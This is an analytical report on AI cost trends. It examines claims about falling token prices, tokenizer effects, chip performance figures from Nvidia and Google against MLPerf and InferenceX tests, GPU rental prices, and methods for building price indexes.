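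Taylor reportedly added that quality had risen by 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, OpenAI reported a score of 82% for GPT-4o mini, while the reference page *GPT-4* lists 86.4% for GPT-4, so the mini got about a third more questions wrong. OpenAI also said that people preferred the mini's chat answers to GPT-4's, so which model is better depends on the use. A forecaster shouldn't add a quality gain to the 100-fold price fall without knowing which test Taylor had in mind.

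Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar comparison a year earlier in *Three Observations* (Altman 2025), where he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he cited a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. None of the GPT-4o prices in the table gives a fall close to that. But 150 is halfway between the 200-fold and 100-fold falls for GPT-4o mini, so he was probably using the mini's prices too.

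Altman's example doesn't match his rule of a tenfold fall each year either. At that rate, the price would fall about 22-fold over 16 months, but his example is a 150-fold fall, or a factor of 43 a year. With the larger GPT-4o, the fall is slower than the rule, at a factor of 3.5 a year for output and about 6 for input. Tenfold might still be a fair average over many models, but the essay gives no other price data to support it. By July 2025 Altman was talking about the falling cost of "each unit of intelligence", as Fortune (2025) quoted him, but AI isn't sold by that unit.

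### Andreessen Horowitz's tenfold a year

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published the same tenfold rate three months before Altman's essay, with a method that readers can follow. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) identified the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. In November 2021 only GPT-3 did, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached the same score for $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year.

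This is a much better basis than two hand-picked models, but the result depends on the start date. The calculation starts in November 2021, when GPT-3 became open to everyone. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, OpenAI was already charging $60 when it launched the service in June 2020. From then, the same 1,000-fold fall took 53 months, which means the price fell by a factor of 4.8 a year. Appenzeller also warned that developers can train models on the test questions, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is.

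Appenzeller listed several causes of the fall in token prices, not all of which belong in a compute forecast. One was thinner profit margins on open-weight models. Another was a move from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which lets a chip do at least four times as much work. That trend can't continue for long because few bits are left to remove. The biggest cause may have been that models got smaller. He noted that a 1-billion-parameter model could now beat a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier.

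A forecast from the research firm Gartner, reported by IT-Online, shows the effect of holding model size fixed. Gartner expects the cost of serving a trillion-parameter model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. A 90% fall over five years is a factor of only 1.6 a year. Gartner's figure is for a provider's future cost of serving a model of fixed size, while Appenzeller's is for past prices at a fixed test score, so both could be right.

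### The token as a unit

All these comparisons treat a token as a fixed amount of text, but the amount varies. Developers change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between 4 and 9 tokens, depending on the model.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o use different tokenizers, which affects the comparisons Taylor and Altman made. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that a Hindi text needs 4.78 times as many tokens as the same text in English under GPT-4's tokenizer, and 1.57 times as many under GPT-4o's. If both tokenizers produce similar token counts for English, customers writing in Hindi got a further price cut of about two-thirds that doesn't appear in the price per token.

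A new tokenizer can also raise the bill without changing the list price. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, $5 and $25, but estimated that the new model's tokenizer produced up to 35% more tokens from the same text. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reported that one developer measured 47% more tokens for technical documentation. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) found that customers who switched models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, paid 12% to 27% more, except on short prompts.

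The same text from the same model can vary in price because a model can sometimes split a string of text into tokens in more than one way. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that one user might pay up to 15% more than another for identical output in German.

Input and output prices change at different rates, which complicates trends further. GPT-4's output tokens cost twice as much as its input tokens, and GPT-5's cost eight times as much. Between the two models, the input price fell 24-fold and the output price only 6-fold, so a speaker can make the decline look larger by quoting only input prices. Appenzeller averaged the two prices, which is a reasonable compromise, but the average gives output half the weight even though output made up under 4% of the coding agent's tokens.

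Reasoning models cause the biggest distortion, because customers pay for the working even though they often never see it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this hidden working made up 94.7% of the cost in the median run. Price per task is:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so the answer costs 1 cent. Its successor costs $5 per million but writes 3,600 tokens of reasoning before a 400-token answer. Those 4,000 tokens cost 2 cents, so the price per task has doubled even though the price per token has halved.

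The new model does perhaps four times as much computation for twice the money, so the price per unit of computation may have halved. A forecaster estimating what a dollar of computing buys would therefore be wrong to use the doubled token price, and someone estimating when AI will undercut a human worker would be wrong to use the halved price of computation. If the new model also correctly answers questions that the old one got wrong, the two token prices are for different products.

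Willison's log includes a case in which a model with cheaper tokens cost more to use. He asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing at its highest effort setting cost 89 cents, against 63 cents for GPT-6 Astra's, although GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens were 20% cheaper. At a lower setting, the newer model's drawing cost less, at 12 cents against 18. One drawing per setting is a tiny sample, but *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a fifth of its comparisons.

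### Prices that went up

Much of the evidence for rapid price falls comes from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's prices since it released GPT-5 in August 2025 look different. Each cell gives the price per million input tokens, then per million output tokens.

| Model family | Flagship | Cheapest model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | $0.05 / $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $0.20 / $1.25 |
| GPT-5.6, at launch | $5 / $30 | $1 / $6 |
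| GPT-5.6, after 30 July 2026 | $5 / $30 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-6 | $10 / $50 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

The flagship's input price rose eightfold in little more than a year. Google raised prices too. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs five times as much for input as Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to dsebastien in *AI API prices are rising*. Google also launched two of its Gemini 4 models at $2 and $10 and announced that both prices would double on 1 December 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, cut the price of its Opus line by 67% with Opus 4.5 in late 2025, as YipitData notes.

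These rises don't show that computing became more expensive. The newer flagships may be larger models, or customers may be willing to pay more for them. The measured price change also depends on which model counts as the successor. The GPT-5.6 flagship was called Sol, and the GPT-6 family has both a Sol and a more expensive flagship, Astra. The input price doubles from $5 to $10 if a forecaster compares the flagships, but falls from $5 to $2 if they compare the two models named Sol.

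*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* sorts models into tiers and finds that prices in the cheapest tier, economy models, halved every 1.1 years, a factor of about 1.9 a year, while flagship prices had almost no trend. But it defines the tiers partly by price, with flagships above $5 per million input tokens and economy models below $0.50. A flagship whose price falls far enough leaves its tier, so the flagship trend looks flatter than it would if the tier kept the same models.

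### The 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna

OpenAI's price cut of 30 July 2026 is a good test of what a single cut can show, because the company explained it in unusual detail. The price of Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, fell from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. Terra, the middle model, became 20% cheaper, and Sol's price stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the price cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before, reported that rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips lowered serving costs by 20%. It also reported that an improved version of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. It said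 better distribution of requests across machines "dramatically reduced" costs, but gave no number.

If the two published gains are independent, they multiply to a factor of about 1.4, which is a 30% fall in cost. An 80% fall in price is a factor of 5, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 to explain. It could come from the unquantified savings, from others that OpenAI didn't mention, or from a lower markup.

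The pattern of cuts across the three models suggests that markup played a large part. OpenAI described improvements to the whole system, and the published figures come from work on serving Sol in particular, yet Sol was the only model whose price didn't fall. Savings shared by all three models can't alone explain cuts of 80%, 20% and zero. Luna may have had savings of its own, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cut its cheapest model most. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted the pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, and that the cut came only three weeks after launch. A fivefold fall every three weeks would compound to a factor of about a trillion over a year, so the cut can't be treated as a trend.

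Suppose the cost of serving Luna fell by only 30%. If the new price covers that cost, the launch price must have been at least 3.5 times the serving cost at launch. If the launch price only just covered the cost, OpenAI is now charging about 29% of what Luna costs to serve. An outsider can't rule out either case from the prices.

The launch price also made the cut look bigger. At $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, Luna costs almost the same as GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model two families earlier, and four times as much for input as GPT-5 nano. Luna is no doubt better than either, so customers did gain, but a forecaster comparing the cheapest GPT-5.4 model with the cheapest GPT-5.6 model on sale in August would find hardly any change in price.

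The new price is more useful to a forecaster than the 80% figure. If OpenAI isn't selling Luna at a loss, by the end of July 2026 it could serve a model of that quality for no more than $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, on average across its customers. GPT-6 Luna later went on sale for half the input price, and Anthropic and Meta matched that price. It is harder for several companies to sell at a loss for months than for one company to do so briefly, though companies with enough investors' money can do so for a long time.

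## How chip makers' performance claims compare with independent tests

The cost of serving a model like Luna depends partly on the chips that run it, and chip makers publish far more about their products than OpenAI or Google do about serving costs. But chip makers' figures can look contradictory. On 16 November 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that each chip in Vera Rubin, its newest system, trained AI models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as one in the previous system. On the same day, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported more than 10 times the throughput per watt.

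Both figures can be true, because the first counts chips used for training and the second counts watts used for serving. But a forecaster needs a single rate for hardware price-performance, and using 1.4 gives a very different forecast from using 10.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips belong to its Hopper generation. The B200 belongs to the next one, Blackwell, and the B300 to an improved version, Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia sells both in ordinary eight-chip servers and, as the GB200 and GB300, in racks that link 72 chips closely enough to work as one machine. Vera Rubin comes in the same kind of rack.

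### What a specification sheet counts

Peak throughput roughly doubles when a chip uses half as many bits for each number. Nvidia's specification sheets give these peaks, in quadrillions (10<sup>15</sup>) of operations per second for each chip:

| Arithmetic | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit | none | 10 | |
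| 4-bit with sparsity | none | 20 | |

Sparsity lets a chip skip operations on zeros when two of every four numbers in a block of the model are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the performance figure on the spec sheet. Few models have zeros in the right places, so customers rarely see the benefit.

In official figures, the GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 on every row that their specification tables share. But comparing the GB200's 4-bit figure with sparsity to the H100's 8-bit figure without it gives a factor of 10, and using the H100's 16-bit figure, also official, gives 20. Even 2.5 overstates the progress in chipmaking, because each Blackwell chip in the GB200 consists of two large pieces of silicon and an H100 has one.

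Using fewer bits is a real gain if the model still works well. *Leading Inference Providers Cut AI Costs by up to 10x* (Koparkar, February 2026) reports that the provider DeepInfra cut its cost for one large model from 20 cents per million tokens on Hopper to 10 cents on Blackwell, and then to 5 cents by moving to 4-bit numbers. The number format therefore accounted for half of the improvement in log terms. Koparkar writes that accuracy held up. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that a 4-bit version of DeepSeek's R1 scored very slightly lower than an 8-bit one on an easy maths test, and they warn that a harder test might show a bigger loss.

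Gains in delivered throughput, the useful output on a real workload, can be larger or smaller than gains in peak speed. Blackwell Ultra's peak speed matches Blackwell's at 8-bit arithmetic and is 1.5 times as high at 4-bit. Patel and colleagues measured gains of up to 1.5 times at 8-bit and only 1.1 times at 4-bit. They suggest that the new chip's software was still immature, which would explain the small 4-bit gain but not the large 8-bit one. Google has acknowledged a similar gap. In April 2026, Pichai told investors that its new training chip, the TPU 8t, has three times the processing power of its predecessor, Ironwood, and twice the performance.

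### Speed, racks and software

Because a chip that handles more requests at once answers each one more slowly, its cost per token depends on how many tokens per second each user gets. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark called InferenceX that measures chips at many speeds. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives these costs per million tokens for 8-bit arithmetic:

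| Tokens per second per user | GB200 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.082 | $0.59 | 7 |
| 77 | $0.091 | $1.45 | 16 |
| 100 | $0.11 | $2.18 | 20 |

A marketing department could truthfully claim a gain of "up to 20 times". But from the first row to the last, the GB200's cost rises by about a third while the H100's nearly quadruples, so most of the extra advantage comes from running the H100 at a speed where it is inefficient. A typical provider of R1 served it at about 35 tokens per second per user in early 2026, according to Patel and colleagues. Customers who need fast answers, such as those running coding agents, get the larger gain, but a forecaster shouldn't apply it to all customers.

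Much of the GB200's advantage also comes from the rack. The B300 and GB300 use the same generation of chip, but the B300 is an eight-chip server and the GB300 is a 72-chip rack. For a 4-bit version of R1, SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at $0.052 in the rack and $0.080 in the server at the lowest of three speeds, and at $0.135 and $0.366 at the middle speed. At the highest speed, the rack costs slightly more. For a newer DeepSeek model at 200 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the GB200 rack as 175% more expensive than the B200.

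Blackwell raised the number of linked chips from Hopper's 8 to 72. Vera Rubin's rack also links 72, so a forecast that extends the Hopper-to-Blackwell trend includes a gain from linking more chips that the next step doesn't repeat.

Some performance claims compare runs that used different numbers of chips without adjusting for the difference. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a 2.7-fold improvement for Blackwell in training Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, but the newer run used twice as many chips. If doubling the chips doubles performance, the improvement per chip was about 1.35-fold.

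Software changes the comparison from month to month. Nvidia reports that its software cut Blackwell's cost per token for DeepSeek V4 by up to a factor of five in a single month. Independent data also show large gains on unchanged hardware. For a later version of that model, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists AMD's MI355X as 40% cheaper per token than in that chip's 12 October result, and the B300 as 56% cheaper than in that chip's 2 October result. Older chips have less room to improve. Patel and colleagues saw no change in the H200's performance on one setup over four months, because the software was already close to the chip's limit.

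A company can make a new chip look better by comparing its performance on current software with an old result for its predecessor. A launch-day test, by contrast, understates the chip's eventual performance because it misses the gains from later tuning. Headlines don't always make clear whether a gain came from hardware or software. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia advertised a 2.7-fold gain that came entirely from software, while AMD advertised a 3.1-fold gain that came from a new chip, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026).

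A per-chip speedup also leaves out power use. In the September 2026 round, Vera Rubin served models 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300, but each chip can draw 2,300 watts, up from 1,400, according to Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). If chips account for all the power, a data centre with a fixed supply could run only 61% as many Vera Rubin chips as GB300s, so its total speed would be 1.5 to 2.3 times as high.

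The chip's price is only part of the cost of owning it. Spread over four years, an H100's $30,000 price comes to 86 cents an hour, while SemiAnalysis estimates the total cost of ownership at $1.17 an hour for a very large cloud company. The firm also estimates that a Blackwell chip costs $1.73 an hour in a server and $1.86 in the larger GB200 rack, so a comparison that ignored the difference would understate the rack's cost by about 7%.

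### Where Sully.ai's 90% came from

Nvidia's February 2026 post about its customers also contains an example that mixes the effect of new hardware with that of a change of model. Sully.ai, which makes software that handles medical notes and coding for doctors, replaced a closed model with open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b, which the provider Baseten runs on Blackwell chips. Sully.ai's inference costs fell by 90%. Baseten had chosen Blackwell after seeing up to 2.5 times as much throughput per dollar as on Hopper.

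The part of this tenfold fall that the new chips can't explain is:

10 ÷ 2.5 = 4

In log terms, the hardware accounts for at most 40% of the fall, and its share could well be smaller. The factor of 2.5 is a maximum, and part of it may not come from the chip, because Baseten was also using 4-bit numbers and Nvidia's latest serving software.

The other factor of four probably came from changing models. The open model may need less computation per token, and the developer of the closed one presumably charged a markup that Sully.ai no longer pays. Koparkar doesn't name the closed model or the chips it ran on. If the closed model already ran on Blackwell, the switch brought no hardware gain.

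Koparkar states that the tenfold saving is relative to the closed model, and VentureBeat reported it that way. But the post opens by saying that Blackwell helps providers cut the cost per token by up to 10 times compared with Hopper. Only one of the four customers described, Sully.ai, reached 10, and its comparison wasn't with Hopper. Nvidia later dropped "up to 10x" from the title, but *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* has the same figures and repeats the comparison with Hopper.

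The other customers' results vary widely. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, cut its cost per query by a factor of 6, but it too had moved away from closed models. Sentient, which compared Blackwell with its own earlier Hopper deployment, improved its cost efficiency by only 25% to 50%. DeepInfra's halving from 20 cents to 10 is the post's cleanest estimate of the effect of changing the chip.

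### Google's 80%

In April 2026, Pichai said that the TPU 8i, Google's new chip for serving models, delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. If so, the same work costs 44% less. Google had announced the previous generation a year earlier, so the claim implies faster improvement than the 49% a year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips in general.

The claim doesn't specify the workload or which cost it uses. Google mostly uses its TPUs itself or rents them out, so "per dollar" could refer to what a chip costs Google or to what a cloud customer pays. The choice can reverse a comparison. Epoch AI gives the older TPU v6e an almost sixfold lead over the H100, based on Google's manufacturing cost and peak throughput. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found nearly the opposite using rental prices and delivered throughput. Aigazine reports that running Llama 3.3 70B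 at 30 tokens per second cost $5.13 per million tokens on the v6e and $1.06 on the H100.

Outsiders have had few chances to check Google's newest chips. For the November 2026 MLPerf training round, Google submitted results for Ironwood but not for its eighth-generation TPUs. According to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google also submitted no TPU to the inference rounds of September 2025 and April 2026. The 80% figure is plausible for one step between generations, but a forecaster should treat it as Google's estimate for a workload it chose.

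### Testing the claims for Vera Rubin

Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin are easier to check because the company entered the system in MLPerf. MLCommons, an industry body whose members include AMD, Intel, Google and Nvidia, runs the benchmark. Training tests measure how long each system takes to train the same model to the same quality. Inference tests measure how fast a system runs a trained model. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the inference tests as open-source and peer-reviewed.

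Vendors still have a lot of influence over MLPerf. They run the tests on their own machines, choose the settings and decide which tests to enter. Their staff also help write the tests. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks employees of Nvidia, Dell, AMD and the smaller company Krai for creating two of them. Rivals review the results, which makes a false one risky, but they can't review results that a vendor chose not to submit. AMD skipped the test using DeepSeek's R1 in the April 2026 round, and told Kim that it would submit DeepSeek results in future. MLPerf also doesn't measure price.

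The measured gain of Vera Rubin over the GB300 depends heavily on the test:

| Workload and measure | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|
| Training, per chip (MLPerf Training) | 1.4 to 2 |
| AI agents, per chip (Epoch AI's model) | about 2.2 |
| Serving models (MLPerf Inference) | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| AI agents, per kilowatt (MLPerf Endpoints, three models) | 5 to 10 |
| AI agents, per chip (MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 only) | 28 |

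MLPerf Endpoints is a new test that simulates coding agents and office software. MLCommons first demonstrated it in March 2026, with submissions from five members including Nvidia, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. The range of 5 to 10 per kilowatt comes from Nvidia (2026). The figure of 28 can be calculated from the details Nvidia published with its claim of more than 10 times the throughput per watt.

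For that claim, Nvidia ran Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, and required each user to get at least 50 tokens per second on average. The Vera Rubin system, with 32 chips and 101 kilowatts of power, handled 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens per second. The GB300 system, with 48 chips and 60 kilowatts, handled 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens per second. Vera Rubin therefore produced 11 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt (410 against 37) and 28 times as many per chip (1,294 against 46).

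The GB300 was handling only one request per chip. Like the H100 at 100 tokens per second, it was near its performance limit, and a comparison at a slower speed would probably have narrowed the gap. MLCommons had also not yet verified the Vera Rubin result. Power doesn't seem to have inflated the ratio, though. Nvidia's calculation used 60 kilowatts for 48 GB300 chips, but they can draw up to 67, so using the higher figure would increase Vera Rubin's advantage.

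Epoch AI, a non-profit funded mainly by philanthropic grants, gives a much lower estimate. Its index models how many requests a chip can handle at once when each one has 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000 new ones. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, Vera Rubin's modelled capacity is 2.2 times that of a GB300. When Epoch AI checked the model against Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted throughput. If Vera Rubin delivered everything the model predicts while the GB300 delivered half, the gain would be about 4.4 times, still far below 28.

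I would take neither 2.2 nor 28 as the general rate.

The MLPerf inference range of 2.5 to 3.7 is the better starting point for serving because it covers several models and more than one speed. Schilling also mentions a 67-fold figure from Nvidia for agent workloads on the same two systems, but a forecaster can safely leave it out.

Nvidia said in February 2026 that Rubin could train large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell (Eassa, *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*). In a similar job in November, 1,024 Vera Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, to the target in 4.14 minutes, while 1,024 Blackwell GB300 chips took 8.03 minutes. Rubin was 1.9 times as fast, which would reduce the number of chips needed by about half rather than the three-quarters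 Nvidia claimed.

Vera Rubin comes closer to the promised factor of 4 when compared with the original Blackwell. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, trained the same model 2.7 times as fast on 256 Vera Rubin chips as on 256 GB200 chips. Eassa was also writing about future models, which may be much larger than DeepSeek-V3 and gain more from the new hardware. The software will improve too. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports that software alone sped up training on unchanged Nvidia hardware by 20% to 85%. Nvidia may therefore still reach a factor of 4, but a February forecast that used that number would have been too high in November.

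Epoch AI's index also shows a weakness in Epoch AI's own price-performance record, which uses peak throughput. In the year to mid-2026, the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations but 4.6-fold in modelled capacity to run agents, so the peak figures understated growth in that capacity by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 in the index, while the next generation has only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. The index's model also takes chip specifications as given, so its method is more independent than its data.

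### A claim that held up

In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the GB200 rack would be up to 30 times as fast as the H100 at inference. Many analysts treated this as salesmanship. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Nvidia had compared a worst case for the older generation at 8-bit precision with a reasonable case for the GB200 at 4-bit precision.

Two years later, Patel and colleagues tested both chips on DeepSeek's R1 and found that Huang had understated the speedup. The GB200 was up to 55 times as fast as the H100 at 75 tokens per second per user, and up to 98 times as fast at 116. The GB200 again used 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 used 8-bit. The H100 ran well-tuned software, so the gap wasn't due to poor software on the older chip.

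Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra cost more, however, and most buyers don't need that speed. After including the higher cost, Patel and colleagues found a gain in tokens per dollar of 9.7 times at 40 tokens per second and 65 times at 116. Huang's "up to 30" was fair for fast service but about three times too high as a guide to cost at ordinary speeds. Nvidia's later claim of a 35-fold lower cost per token also falls within the measured range. Eassa based that claim on the same benchmark and says it applies to fast service.

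The type of model matters as much as the speed. R1 is a large mixture-of-experts model that suits a 72-chip rack. Artificial Analysis tested the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token. At rental prices, several Hopper and Blackwell systems cost between $1.06 and $1.45 per million tokens. The H100 was at the bottom of that range, so the newer chips saved no money in this test.

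InferenceX isn't fully independent of the companies it tests. Nvidia supplied the machines for its own chips, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD helped tune them. The results therefore show what experts can get from a chip, which may be more than an ordinary customer gets. SemiAnalysis, which runs the tests, also sells research on the industry, including the cost model that converts the measured speeds into dollars. But it publishes the code and reports results unfavourable to its suppliers, such as the speeds at which a GB200 rack performs worse than a plain server.

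When Patel and colleagues wrote about the benchmark, it used random text and reused none of it between requests, so real services can be cheaper. It has since added a more realistic test with agents. The benchmark can also show where a claim stops applying. Eassa wrote that the GB300 costs up to 1.5 times less per token than the GB200 when a model reads 128,000 tokens at a time, but with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* shows the GB300 costing 10% to 18% more.

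### What a chip costs to rent

All these costs are for users who own their chips. Many AI companies rent them, and rents include a markup that can move in the opposite direction to hardware costs. Hopper rents rose as demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips. Before late 2025, most observers had expected those rents to fall sharply as Blackwell arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

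The size of the rise in GPU rental prices depends on whose data one uses. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that prices rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 between January and October 2026. These figures come from Ornn, which sells price data, via the investor Andreessen Horowitz. In a rival index from Silicon Data, whose investors include Bank of America and Citi, the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. The index's B200 price rose less than 20%, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026).

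The two firms disagree mostly about the B200's starting price. Tunguz recorded Ornn's price as $2.31 in early March and $4.95 six weeks later, when it was close to Silicon Data's. A forecaster who combined one firm's percentage rise with the other's dollar price would get the starting price badly wrong.

Advertised prices for renting an H100 are higher than what renters pay. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius had just raised its list price to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Even the transaction price is 2.3 times the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates an H100 costs a large owner. At the transaction price, the H100's cost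 per million tokens rises from $0.59 to $1.38.

Higher rental prices can cancel a new chip generation's gain in peak computation per dollar. In January 2026, according to Silicon Data's prices, a B200 cost about 2.5 times as much to rent as an H100. Its peak throughput was higher by roughly the same factor, so a dollar bought about the same peak computation on either chip. By August, the B200 offered more peak computation per dollar than the H100, but around 12% less than it had in January. Over the same months, better software increased the number of tokens each chip produced, so the cost per token may still have fallen.

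Baseten, the provider in the Sully.ai example, faced a much steeper rise. Its suppliers told it in 2026 that its B200 leases would cost about 94% more from October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). If Hopper rents had stayed the same, this increase would cut the gain in throughput per dollar from up to 2.5 times to up to 1.3 times. If Hopper rents had risen 35%, as Ornn reports for the H100, the gain would be up to about 1.7 times.

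The shortage may have started to ease. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips, replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and were still rising for large, well-connected ones. Public indexes of hourly rents give little information about these large blocks, which are the ones that matter for training the biggest models.

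Price data are improving, at least for smaller renters. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for commodities, launched daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips, in dollars per chip-hour and per million output tokens. Forecasters can divide the first price by the second to find how many million tokens S&P assumes a chip produces in an hour. They can then see whether a lower token price reflects lower rent or higher assumed output.

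## Independent measures of how fast AI is getting cheaper

Neither chip rents nor token prices account for how good the model is. To measure how fast a given level of AI capability is getting cheaper, researchers have to compare models of equal quality at different dates, even though developers keep replacing their models with better ones. They mostly use a threshold method, a matched-model index or a hedonic index, which can produce very different estimates from the same price list.

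Here is an imaginary market in which each model's capability has a simple score:

| Model | Capability | January price | December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 2 | not yet on sale | $2 |
| D | 3 | not yet on sale | $4 |

The threshold method fixes a level of capability, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and compares the prices. Appenzeller used this method to calculate Andreessen Horowitz's tenfold rate. At a capability of 2, the cheapest model was B at $4 in January and C at $2 in December, so the price fell by 50%. At a capability of 1, the lowest price was $2 in both months, so the price did not change. For a capability of 3, there is no January price to compare with.

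A matched-model index measures changes in each model's own price, without adjusting for capability. The researcher divides each December price by the same model's January price and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. In this market both ratios are 1, so the index doesn't change. If the seller had cut A from $2 to $1.80, the ratios would be 0.9 and 1, and the index would fall by about 5%. C and D can't be included until they have two prices each, so the index never reflects the fact that C offers B's capability at half the price.

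This gap is serious in the AI market because developers tend to launch new models and leave the prices of old ones unchanged. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that sellers of proprietary models do this, and OpenAI's unchanged prices for GPT-4 are an example.

A hedonic index uses all six prices in the table. It fits them to a regression of log price on capability and month:

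log(price) = α + β × capability + δ<sub>month</sub> + error

Here β is how much more sellers charge, in logs, for one more unit of capability. The month effect δ is how high prices are in that month for models of equal capability, and its change from January to December is the index. For this market the best-fitting β is 0.42. The regression also guarantees that:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

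The average log price is the same in both months, but average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. The index therefore changes by 0 − 0.42 × 0.5 = −0.21, a fall of 19%.

The price of AI in this market fell by 50% on the threshold method, by 19% on the hedonic method and not at all on the matched-model method. The hedonic fall is smaller than the threshold fall because A and B are still on sale at their old prices, and the regression gives them as much weight as C and D. If sellers had withdrawn A and B, the hedonic index would have fallen by 50%, and the matched-model index would have had no models to compare.

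### The cheapest way to reach a given score

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI applied the threshold method to six benchmarks. One is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. The table lists each model that set a new low price for scoring at least 33%. Each price is an average that weights the input price three times as heavily as the output price.

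| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

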